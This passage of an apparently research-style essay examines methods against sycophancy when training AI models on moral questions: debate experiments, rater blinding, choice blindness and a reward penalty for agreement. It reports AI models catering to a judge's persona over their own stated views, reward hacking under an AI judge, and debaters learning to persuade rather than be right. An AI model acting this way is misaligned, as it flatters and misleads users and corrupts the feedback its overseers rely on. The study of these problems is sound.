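| 0.85 | at least 90% of the time | at least 71% of the time |

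Competition hurts at a prior of 0.80 because readers would have kept reading a lone outlet after an unwelcome report. At 0.85 they would have stopped reading it, and a rival that publishes the same news makes the news more believable. If the truth never comes out, as with the moral part of the care-home question, the two rivals don't report honestly at any prior the model covers.

Unlike these readers, a debate judge has to hear both sides and is given reasons instead of bare verdicts. Any benefit of debate on moral questions has to come from those reasons because, if the model is right, a judge given only two conflicting answers will pick the one they already believed.

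### Judges with opposed views of COVID-19

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) introduced this comparison. Judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read, and debate helped them more than consultancy did. In earlier experiments, debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' accuracy.

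For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected 68 judges by their views on COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. Each judge first said whether the claim was true and how confident they were, then answered again after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

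| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). More than half of that gap existed before any arguments were made, because sceptics happened to start with lower accuracy in the consultancy sessions. Sceptics' accuracy rose by 7 points with debate and 5 with consultancy. So debate helped both groups by about the same amount, and they differed mainly in how they responded to the single adviser in consultancy.

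Judges still favoured the side they began with after hearing a debate. According to the published rates of changed answers, the side that matched the judge's first answer won about 74% of debates. Much of this advantage was deserved, because first answers were right more than half the time. But judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 45% of the time, so false claims won more than half of the debates in which the judge already believed them. Confidence appeared to make this worse. Judges changed 62% of the wrong answers they had given with less than 40% confidence, compared with 33% of those they had given with more than 70%.

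In the consultancy sessions, where a lone consultant argued for an assigned answer, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 86% of sessions when that answer matched their first one and in 60% when it did not. An assistant that was rewarded for convincing the judge and could choose which answer to argue for would therefore learn to choose the judge's first answer.

### Panels and AI judges

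In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments on less politically charged subjects. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also believe a false statement about how the United States regulated them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a pair of statements without knowing what the judge believed.

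Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The project's 507 participants were spread over five experiments, so each result rests on far fewer people. The debate group also started 10 points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

If debate changes what people believe about a topic, and not only which statement they pick, it should also help with related questions that nobody debated. In one test, accuracy on such questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transfers, but the p-value was 1.0, so the test provides no good evidence that it does.

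Taking a weighted vote among several people who heard a debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges talk to each other was riskier. In panels that lacked diversity, judges who held the minority view changed their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even when the correct judges were more confident. In diverse panels the pattern reversed.

When the judges were AIs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. No way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. This is a serious limitation because developers need huge numbers of verdicts and will want AI judges to produce them. Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic because, in their study, AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5%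 accurate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

A weighted vote works on factual claims because the judges' mistakes partly cancel out. On the care-home question, it would return whichever view had the most weighted votes after the debate.

### Training with debate

The debaters in these experiments did not learn from winning or losing. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) had already reported that judges became more accurate after debaters trained against copies of themselves. Each question was about a story and had two possible answers, and the debaters had to defend the wrong one half the time.

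In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate produces better answers. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI judge in place of human raters.) Their Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The model being trained wrote a solution as the solver, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that it was correct, and the critic's reward was the share that it was wrong.

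With the judge alone, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. With the critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more. Kenton and colleagues could see the peak only because they had the right answers. On a moral question, a developer would not know when to stop training, so they would need a method that does not get worse as training continues.

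In their design, though, the solver picks its own answer and the critic attacks it. A solver answering the son could still choose the verdict that suits the judge, and only the critic would challenge it. A critic can point to a wrong equation more easily than to a wrong weighing of consent against safety. Kenton and colleagues caution that value judgments may behave differently from mathematics, because without an objective answer a judge will find it harder to tell sound reasoning from sycophantic or merely plausible arguments.

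One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, because conceding earned no reward. If the task were moral advice, a critic trained this way would attack a fair answer to the son as readily as a careless one, and the judge would have to work out which objections mattered.

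As with any reward based on a judge's verdicts, debaters can learn to win by exploiting the judge's errors.

### Moral questions and the judge's persona

Members of the same group had tried debate on questions without agreed answers before they studied human judges. For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models for their views several times, in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which no model's answer changed with the wording.

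The researchers then described to each model a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own answer, and asked which side it would prefer to defend. In one case, they told a model that had put duty above retribution that the judge was vindictive and drawn to vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge over their own stated view. They did so in both consultancy and debate, so the prospect of facing an opponent did not remove the tendency.

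These models behaved much as the table of win rates predicts for debaters who can choose their answers, even though nobody had trained them to win debates. A developer who wants the judge to hear both sides of the care-home question should therefore assign the sides and hide the judge's stance from the debaters. A debater who knows that the judge once worked in a care home can tailor its arguments even when it can't choose its side.

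The judge that decided the debates was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and given no persona, so the experiment doesn't show whether catering to the judge would have worked. It did measure how persuasive the debaters were, and they won more often when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5 compared arguments that the same debater had written for each side, it rated those against the debater's own view as better, especially for clarity and relevance.

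This creates a difficulty that assigning sides cannot solve. Suppose earlier training has taught a model that overriding a refusal is wrong. When two copies of it debate the son's question, the one defending "wrong" argues more persuasively. Swapping their sides doesn't help, because both copies hold the same view. The debate then passes earlier raters' opinions on to the next assistant while appearing to be a fair contest. Using debaters from several developers might help, but only if those models had learned different views.

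The second debater had a significant advantage when it could see what the first had just said. Having both write at the same time, then showing the judge the arguments in both orders, avoids this.

Moral questions are also hard to debate by following a single line of argument. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, a debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's points, which keeps debates short. But the case for respecting the mother's refusal may combine her promise while she was well, her feelings about her house and the distress of moving, none of them decisive alone. Showing that one of these is weak doesn't show that the others together are. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could present an overall weighing and the other could challenge any part of it. They say this works when considerations simply add up, but aren't sure it works otherwise.

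### Measuring debate without an answer key

The studies with human judges show that debate can move people with opposed views towards a documented fact. This matters for the factual part of the son's question, where a judge may hold a mistaken belief about falls or dementia as firmly as some people hold one about masks. For the moral part, accuracy has no agreed meaning. The best evidence for debate in the COVID-19 study was that wrong answers changed more often than right ones, but on a moral question a researcher could only count how many people moved in each direction, not say which direction was correct.

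A developer can still measure several things.

To test whether judges take in the other side's reasons, the evaluation has them write the best reason for the answer they reject, once before the debate and once after. People who hold that answer then rate how fairly each version states their view, without knowing which was written after the debate. If the ratings don't rise, the judges have not taken in the other side's reasons.

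Evaluators need to count changes of mind in both directions, because a debate can shift the overall split even when both sides lose the same proportion of supporters. Suppose 200 judges hear the care-home debate. At first 140 say "wrong" and 60 say "permissible". Afterwards 28 of the 140 and 12 of the 60 have switched. The share saying "wrong" falls from 70% to 62%, although each side lost 20% of its supporters. If 42 of the 140 and only 3 of the 60 had switched, the debate would have moved people mostly towards "permissible". Evaluators also need a separate group that answers twice without hearing a debate, to show how many people would have switched anyway.

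**Stability.** The developer asks the judges again a month later. If most of those who switched sides have switched back, they were probably responding to the debaters' performance. Similarly, Irving and colleagues propose asking for the judge's opinion after each statement in the debate. If every new statement, including the last, swings the judge back to the other side, the debate has not settled the question.

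Judges could be well informed, evenly persuadable and stable after a debate but still wrong, if both debaters left out the same consideration. Researchers can detect one kind of error without an answer key, though. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing subjects on which people's unaided answers are prone to a known bias, then testing whether longer debates reduce it. The boxcar cases would suit this test, because the order in which people read them changes their judgments and nobody thinks it should. If the effect of order shrank after a debate, judges would be responding more to the cases themselves.

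### Does debate reward persuasion?

Debaters earn reward for convincing a judge, whether or not they are right. Irving and colleagues raise this worry themselves, writing that such training "sounds similar to training for deception". A persuasive adviser can do a lot of damage in consultancy, where nobody argues the other side. In Rahman and colleagues' study, when a consultant argued for a false answer against a judge who had the right one, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time.

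The main reply is that an opponent limits this damage. When judges who began with the right answer heard one debater argue for the false answer and another defend the truth, only 15% changed their minds. A second reply is that ordinary RLHF already rewards whatever convinces the rater, and it gives nobody a reason to point out what is misleading. A developer could instead reward both debaters for honesty rather than for winning, but without an independent test of honesty, it could end up rewarding them for telling the same lie.

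These replies depend on the assumption that being right makes a debater easier to believe, and the evidence for that is mixed. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with access to the right answers, rewarding it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were noisy. The judges who abandoned correct answers under pressure from a panel are further evidence against the assumption.

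On moral questions, the reply about opponents applies to only part of what a debater might say. Suppose one debater describes the mother lying on her kitchen floor all night, unable to reach the telephone. The other can point out that this is unlikely and give the actual figure. But it cannot prove that the image has made the judge care too much about safety, because there is no agreed amount to care. It can only answer with its own image, such as the mother crying in a room she never wanted. If judges respond to images, both debaters will learn to supply them. Even if the two are equally skilled, the one arguing for safety has more vivid material, because a fall is easier to picture than a loss of independence.

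The son may also end up talking to a system that has learned to persuade. In the original proposal, the debater and the assistant are the same model, so the assistant keeps whatever it learned about winning over judges, but no opponent is there to answer it. A developer could keep the debaters separate and train the assistant only on the verdicts. That assistant would have less practice at persuasion, but the verdicts it learned from would still come from debates that persuasive systems had won.

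## Keeping raters from knowing which answer they agree with

A judge who has heard both sides of a debate still knows which side matches their own view. Blinding withholds information that would let a rater see which answer agrees with a given stance. Medical researchers similarly give some patients a placebo so that hopes for the new drug can't bias anyone's report of whether it worked.

### What a developer can hide

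The son's leaning is the easiest thing to remove. His message says he has probably decided to go ahead with the move. The assistant reads the whole message, but the developer deletes that sentence from the rater's copy, along with phrases such as "you're right to" from the answers. The rater can't favour the answer that supports the son if nothing shows which one does. AI judges may need this protection too. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had language models choose between two answers and then explicitly pressured them to change their choice. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching was 91%.

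Deleting the son's opinion takes care because the same sentence may also contain relevant facts, as in "I can't cope any more, so she has to go." Deleting that whole sentence would leave raters puzzled by an answer that mentions his exhaustion.

To hide the verdict, the assistant must write its analysis and conclusion separately. The rater sees only the analysis, which covers what the mother said while she was well, how likely she is to fall again, what carers could do and how these points bear on each other. A rater who puts "wrong to override" at 0.7 then has no stated conclusion to agree with.

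The developer can also disguise the case. A rater whose grandmother was miserable in a care home may lean towards "wrong" because of that memory and not because of any principle about consent. Suppose a second AI model turns the son's question into this one:

When he was well, a retired fisherman told his brother that he would never live ashore. He now lives alone on his boat, forgets his medication and has fallen twice on deck. His brother owns the mooring and could withdraw it, which would force the fisherman into supervised housing. Would that be permissible?

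The same model rewrites both answers to fit the fisherman's case. The rater chooses between the rewritten answers, and the developer records the choice as a rating of the originals. This keeps the rater's feelings about care homes from affecting the rating. A belief that a person's refusal should almost always prevail can still affect it, because that belief applies equally to the fisherman.

### Separating the person who asks from the person who rates

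A simpler way to weaken the link between user and rater is to have someone other than the user rate the answers. But raters who share the user's belief may still favour an answer that agrees with the user because it matches their own view, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement.

If raters strongly favor answers they agree with, sycophantic answers should gain the most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person always shares the user's stance. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but do not test, that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent people.

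Having people other than the asker rate the answers could remove the reward for agreeing with the asker, but the assistant would still gain by agreeing with most of its raters. Suppose people pick the answer that matches their own stance 60% of the time. If the son rates answers to his own question, agreeing with him earns an extra reward of 0.41. Now suppose other people rate the answers, 70% of them lean towards "wrong", and they have no wish to support the son. An answer that says "wrong" wins 54% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), which gives it a reward advantage of 0.16. Since the son leans towards "permissible", agreeing with him now lowers the assistant's reward.

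The figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues are relevant to the conjecture but inconclusive. On contested moral and interpersonal claims, the margin in favour of agreeable answers was largest in Chatbot Arena, the only one of their three collections in which users rate answers to their own messages. Across all comparisons, however, the margin was larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena. The collections also differ in their questions, their participants and the models that wrote the answers, and any of these differences could explain the pattern.

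An experiment could test the conjecture directly:

1. Researchers recruit people who face a real moral decision. Each person writes a question to an assistant and says which way they lean.
2. For each question, the researchers prepare two equally careful answers with opposite verdicts.
3. The author of the question rates the pair. So do strangers who share the author's stance and strangers who hold the opposite one, all of whom stated their views beforehand.
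4. Half of the strangers, chosen at random, see the author's leaning. The others read a version without it.
5. The researchers train one reward model on the authors' choices and another on the strangers', then compare how much each rewards agreement with the user.

Comparing strangers who hold opposite stances, with the user's leaning hidden, would measure how much raters favor answers they agree with. Revealing the leaning would show how much raters want to support the user. Any further difference between users and like-minded strangers who see the leaning would come from being the user, for example from having to live with the decision. The researchers would need about 1,530 independent comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 55% in how often raters choose the agreeing answer.

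### Reviewers who do not see the results

Scientific journals have a similar problem with verdicts, because a reviewer who dislikes a finding may blame the method. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested this on 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviourist psychology. He sent them a manuscript about an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity later reduces their interest in it, which behaviourists generally denied. The introduction and methods were the same in every copy. One group saw results that supported the behaviourist view, another saw contrary results, and a third saw no results. (Two more groups saw ambiguous results.)

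The manuscript also contained an accidental error, an impossible even division of eight children into three groups. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 and the share of reviewers who noticed the error.

| Results in the manuscript | Quality of methods | Recommendation to publish | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported the reviewers' view | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Contradicted it | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
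| None | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |

Reviewers judged identical methods to be worse when they led to an unwelcome result. Reviewers who saw no results were about as willing to publish as those who saw welcome ones. The groups were small, with 12 to 14 reviews each, and Mahoney inferred the reviewers' views from their work for the journal instead of asking them.

The last column of the table shows a possible drawback of blinding. Reviewers who disliked the results found the error most often, whereas blind reviewers missed it nearly two thirds of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, since a table of results gave the other reviewers a second clue. If dislike of a conclusion makes people check more carefully, hiding it may make scrutiny more consistent without improving it. A developer could give blind raters a fixed list of faults to look for, or plant known errors to measure how many they catch.

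Blinding also does nothing about ordinary disagreement between reviewers. Mahoney asked reviewers to predict how closely their ratings of the methods would match, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They predicted 0.69, but the actual figure was 0.03.

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found the same bias in both parapsychologists and sceptics, who gave higher ratings to studies whose results matched their beliefs. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. They judged an invented study of telepathy with either good or poor methods and either positive or negative results. The effect seemed stronger among sceptics, though the difference was only marginally significant. In a separate experiment with graduate students,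 the effect was larger among those with stronger prior beliefs.

Journals have made results-blind review a regular procedure through registered reports. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data, so the first reviewers may guess how the study will turn out but can't know. If they approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers stick to the plan. A second review checks that they did and that their conclusions follow from the data.

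An assistant could answer the son in two rounds as well. Before learning anything about his mother, it would state when a family may overrule a refusal, for example only if the person can no longer understand the danger and carers at home have not been enough. Raters would score these conditions. The developer would then reveal the facts, the assistant would give its verdict, and other raters would check whether the verdict followed from the conditions. Sympathy for this mother couldn't affect the first score. But raters who put consent first would still prefer stricter conditions, so the assistant could earn reward by making them stricter.

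### Hiding a person's own position

Rawls later proposed a different kind of blinding, asking what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy in it. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* draws on this idea when it discusses deliberate ignorance as a remedy for bias.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this approach in five studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were computer programs. Some members' fields had many more trees than others, and a larger harvest brought a larger bonus. Participants chose a principle for the assistant, either to help the worst-off members or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping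 those with the best fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others learned it only afterwards.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 to 37.6. Two larger studies gave odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. A ratio of 2.6 would raise the share making this choice from 50% to 72%. The effect also appeared in a fourth study, in which participants knew that the other group members were programs.

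The researchers then assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to gain by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. The veil did not have this effect on people who had chosen the largest total harvest and now stood to gain by switching, as 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept their principle.

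For the care-home question, a developer could ask raters to choose an answer as if they might turn out to be the mother, the son or his sister. This might help a rater who is also caring for a parent and sees the case only from the son's side. But most raters have nothing to gain from either answer, so the veil would remove less bias. Weidinger and colleagues hid what participants stood to gain but let them see the principles, so someone who already valued equality could still vote for it.

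In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of who would receive what. The veil then had no significant effect on people's choices (p = 0.21), though with 235 participants the study could have missed a moderate effect. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people may need a verbal description to reason effectively about moral questions. If so, a developer who removes every word that hints at a verdict may also remove the wording that makes raters think about the moral problem.

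### People who defend answers they did not choose

Hiding whether an answer matches raters' stances matters most if they hold those stances firmly. Experiments on choice blindness suggest that many don't. In these experiments, a researcher secretly swaps a person's choice for its opposite and asks the person to explain the swapped choice.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles, and others rated current issues such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight terrorism. When participants turned the page over, a hidden slip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed a reversed set of statements. Someone who had agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should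 be permitted.

The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain some of their ratings, including two that the trick had reversed. Participants corrected fewer than half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Most participants (69%) failed to correct at least one reversal, and people often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked. Those with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice, but even when the original rating was a 1 or a 9, participants left 31% of reversals uncorrected. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

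Wu used a similar trick on 50 people who were comparing pairs of AI answers. Four times per person, Wu showed them the answer they had just rejected, labelled as their choice, on the next page and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

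This does not mean that 91% of preference data is wrong, because the swap came after the choice and did not change the recorded label. Participants could also no longer see the two answers side by side, and they may have cared little about the questions. Hall and colleagues' participants, who were defending their own moral opinions, noticed the swaps much more often.

Both experiments still give a developer reason to distrust a single record of a rater's stance. A rater who says 0.7 today might accept 0.3 tomorrow if a form showed it as their earlier answer. The developer should ask raters more than once, in separate sessions, without reminding them of their earlier answers. Raters' stated reasons are even weaker evidence. If people can fluently justify a choice they never made, a rater who says they preferred an answer for its reasoning may still have been influenced by its verdict.

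AI judges don't clearly solve this problem. Nine of the 15 models in Wu's study almost always detected when the researcher misreported their earlier choice, but some apparently relied on rereading their own explanations. When Wu had the models give a choice without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of false reports rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

Wu also tested how unreliable labels affect training by reversing some of the choices in HH-RLHF. For a small reward model, reversing about 16% of them halved the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers. Reversing 10% lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. Reversing choices between answers of nearly equal reward did far more damage than reversing the same number of clear choices. Two good answers to the son that reach opposite verdicts are likely to have nearly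 equal reward.

### Why blinding fails

Raters can often guess a hidden verdict from the argument. Hall and colleagues relied on this when they analysed what their participants had said. They removed every explicit mention of which way a participant had rated a statement, then had three people judge from the remaining words which side the participant was arguing for. Similarly, an analysis that spends four paragraphs on the mother's promise and one on her falls probably concludes "wrong to override".

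Suppose that when a rater thinks they know which of two answers shares their stance, they choose it 60% of the time. The table shows how much reward for agreement remains when some of these guesses are correct.

| Correct guesses | Matching answer wins | Reward advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 50% | 0.00 |
| 80% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.41 |

If raters can guess the verdict correctly 80% of the time, more than half of the original advantage remains. Training may also make the verdict easier to guess, because an assistant that earns more reward when it hints at a popular verdict will learn to hint. The developer should therefore ask raters to guess the verdict after they have scored the analysis, and repeat this check as training continues.

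Giving equal space to both sides would make the verdict harder to guess, but it would also hide the assistant's judgment about which side is stronger. Some answers can't be divided into reasons and a verdict. "Nobody else has the right to decide where she lives" is both, and if the developer deletes it to hide the verdict, the rater can't assess the argument.

A partial solution is to borrow the second round of review from registered reports. Raters score the analysis before seeing the verdict and can't change that score later. They then mark only whether the verdict follows from the analysis. A rater's stance can still affect this second mark, so the developer has to decide how much it counts. An assistant can attach any verdict to a good analysis without losing reward if the mark counts for nothing, but it can again earn reward by agreeing with raters if the mark counts for a lot.

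Disguising the case can change facts that matter morally, so a rater could reasonably say "permissible" about the fisherman and "wrong" about the mother. A fall may drown the fisherman but only bruise the mother, and his boat could come loose and hit someone else's. A son may owe his mother more than one brother owes another. The brother owns the mooring, so he would be withdrawing a favour, whereas the son would be moving his mother out of her own house.

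If raters judge the two cases differently, the developer can't tell whether the disguise removed a prejudice or changed the problem. Several disguises with different flaws would help. In one, the fisherman could own his mooring, and in another, a daughter could be deciding for a father who lives in a remote mountain hut. If raters prefer the same reasoning in every version, their feelings about care homes probably aren't the reason. But someone still has to decide which facts each disguise must preserve, and people who disagree about the mother may disagree about that too.

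### Measuring the agreement that remains

When blinding fails, the developer can let raters see the verdicts and measure how much their stances affect the ratings. To do this, the developer records the raters' stances in advance, then shows raters on both sides the same two answers, one for each verdict. Several studies have recorded people's beliefs first. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, found that 94 participants rated a study's methods more highly when its result confirmed a belief they had already stated. In an experiment on political arguments, described in PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, agreement affected ratings about three times as much as argument quality did.

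*I Am Right, You Are Wrong* reports an experiment on violent video games that shows how the measurement works. People who believed that such games have harmful effects gave an average rating of 4.71 to a study that found an effect and 3.21 to one that found none. Sceptics gave the same studies 3.36 and 4.15. Believers favoured the first study by 1.50 points, and sceptics favoured the second by 0.79. On average, agreeing with a rater's belief raised a study's rating by about 1.1 points (half of 1.50 + 0.79). The first study also had an advantage of about 0.4 points whatever the rater believed (half of 1.50 − 0.79).

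The same method works when raters choose between answers to the son, once the developer converts the percentages into rewards with the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose raters who lean towards "wrong" choose the answer that says "wrong" 66% of the time, and raters who lean towards "permissible" choose that same answer 46% of the time.

1. The first group gives the "wrong" answer a reward advantage of ln(0.66/0.34), or 0.66.
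2. The second group gives it an advantage of ln(0.46/0.54), or −0.16.
3. Half the difference between these figures is 0.41, the effect of the rater's own stance.
4. Their average is 0.25, the advantage that remains after removing that effect.

If 70% of raters lean towards "wrong", the uncorrected data would give that verdict an advantage of 0.41 instead of 0.25. The correction stops a verdict from gaining reward just because more raters share it.

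This calculation works even if one answer is better than the other, because both groups rate the same pair. But the remaining 0.25 could reflect either better reasoning or a mistake both groups make. Giving the groups equal weight also assumes that neither is better at recognising a good answer, much like Elga's equal weight view. If one group is better informed, the correction discards some of its knowledge.

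Existing preference data rarely allow this correction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that such datasets don't always identify which rater made each choice. Without that information, a developer could not link choices to stances even by contacting the raters again. New ratings would have to record both the choice and the rater's stance.

Agreement with the user is easier to measure because the developer can write the user's stance into the message. Raters see the same two answers with two versions of the message, one in which the son leans towards moving his mother and one in which he leans against it. If the facts are otherwise identical, half the difference in reward between the versions is the effect of his leaning.

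### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction for the reward itself. The developer subtracts a penalty from every answer that agrees with a user's false stance:

λ* = max{0, (1/β) · log(m1/m0)}

Here β is the optimisation pressure and log is the natural logarithm. The developer computes m1 by averaging exp(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m0 by averaging it over the model's other answers. If m1 is no larger than m0, training won't increase agreement, so the penalty is zero.

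Suppose β = 1 and the starting model agrees with the user half the time. Each agreeing answer earns a reward of 1.0, and every other answer earns 0.6. Then m1 is exp(1.0), or 2.72, m0 is exp(0.6), or 1.82, and λ* is 0.4. Without the penalty, training would raise agreement from 50% to about 60%. With the penalty, every answer earns 0.6, and agreement stays at 50%.

In this example, the penalty equals the agreement gap because rewards don't vary within either group. Suppose half of the agreeing answers earn 2.0, the other half earn 0 and every other answer earns 1.0. The gap in average reward is zero, but λ* is 0.43 at β = 1 and 0.86 at β = 5. Stronger optimisation concentrates on the agreeing answers that score 2.0, so it takes a larger penalty to keep agreeing answers as a whole from becoming more common.

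Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty stops agreement from rising above its original level with the smallest possible change to ordinary training. It subtracts the same amount from the score of every agreeing answer to a given question, so careful agreement still scores higher than careless agreement. But it doesn't reduce existing sycophancy. A model that endorsed a false stance 80% of the time before this training may still do so afterwards.

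They did not test this exact penalty in training, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. They suggest using one penalty for all prompts with false stances, because calculating λ* separately for each would take too much computation. The method also needs a program that can detect agreement, and a model in training may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. For example, an assistant could advise the son on how to choose a good care home without saying that he is right.

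A larger problem is that the penalty applies only to stances the developer knows are false, and nobody can list the false stances on moral questions. Penalising agreement with every moral stance would also penalise agreement with the right ones.

Suppose a doctor has found that the mother no longer understands the danger, and the son leans towards moving her. At β = 1, answers that agree with him earn 2.2 more reward than those that disagree, mostly because they give weight to the doctor's finding. Without a penalty, training would raise agreement from 50% to 90%. The penalty would also be 2.2, which would return agreement to 50% and cancel everything the assistant had gained from better reasoning.

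The developer could instead subtract only the part of the advantage that comes from the son's leaning, as measured with the two versions of his message. If that part is 0.41, agreement would settle at about 86%. This smaller correction doesn't require anyone to know whether the son is right. But it treats his leaning as no evidence either way, although he may have seen things in a year of looking after his mother that he left out of his message.
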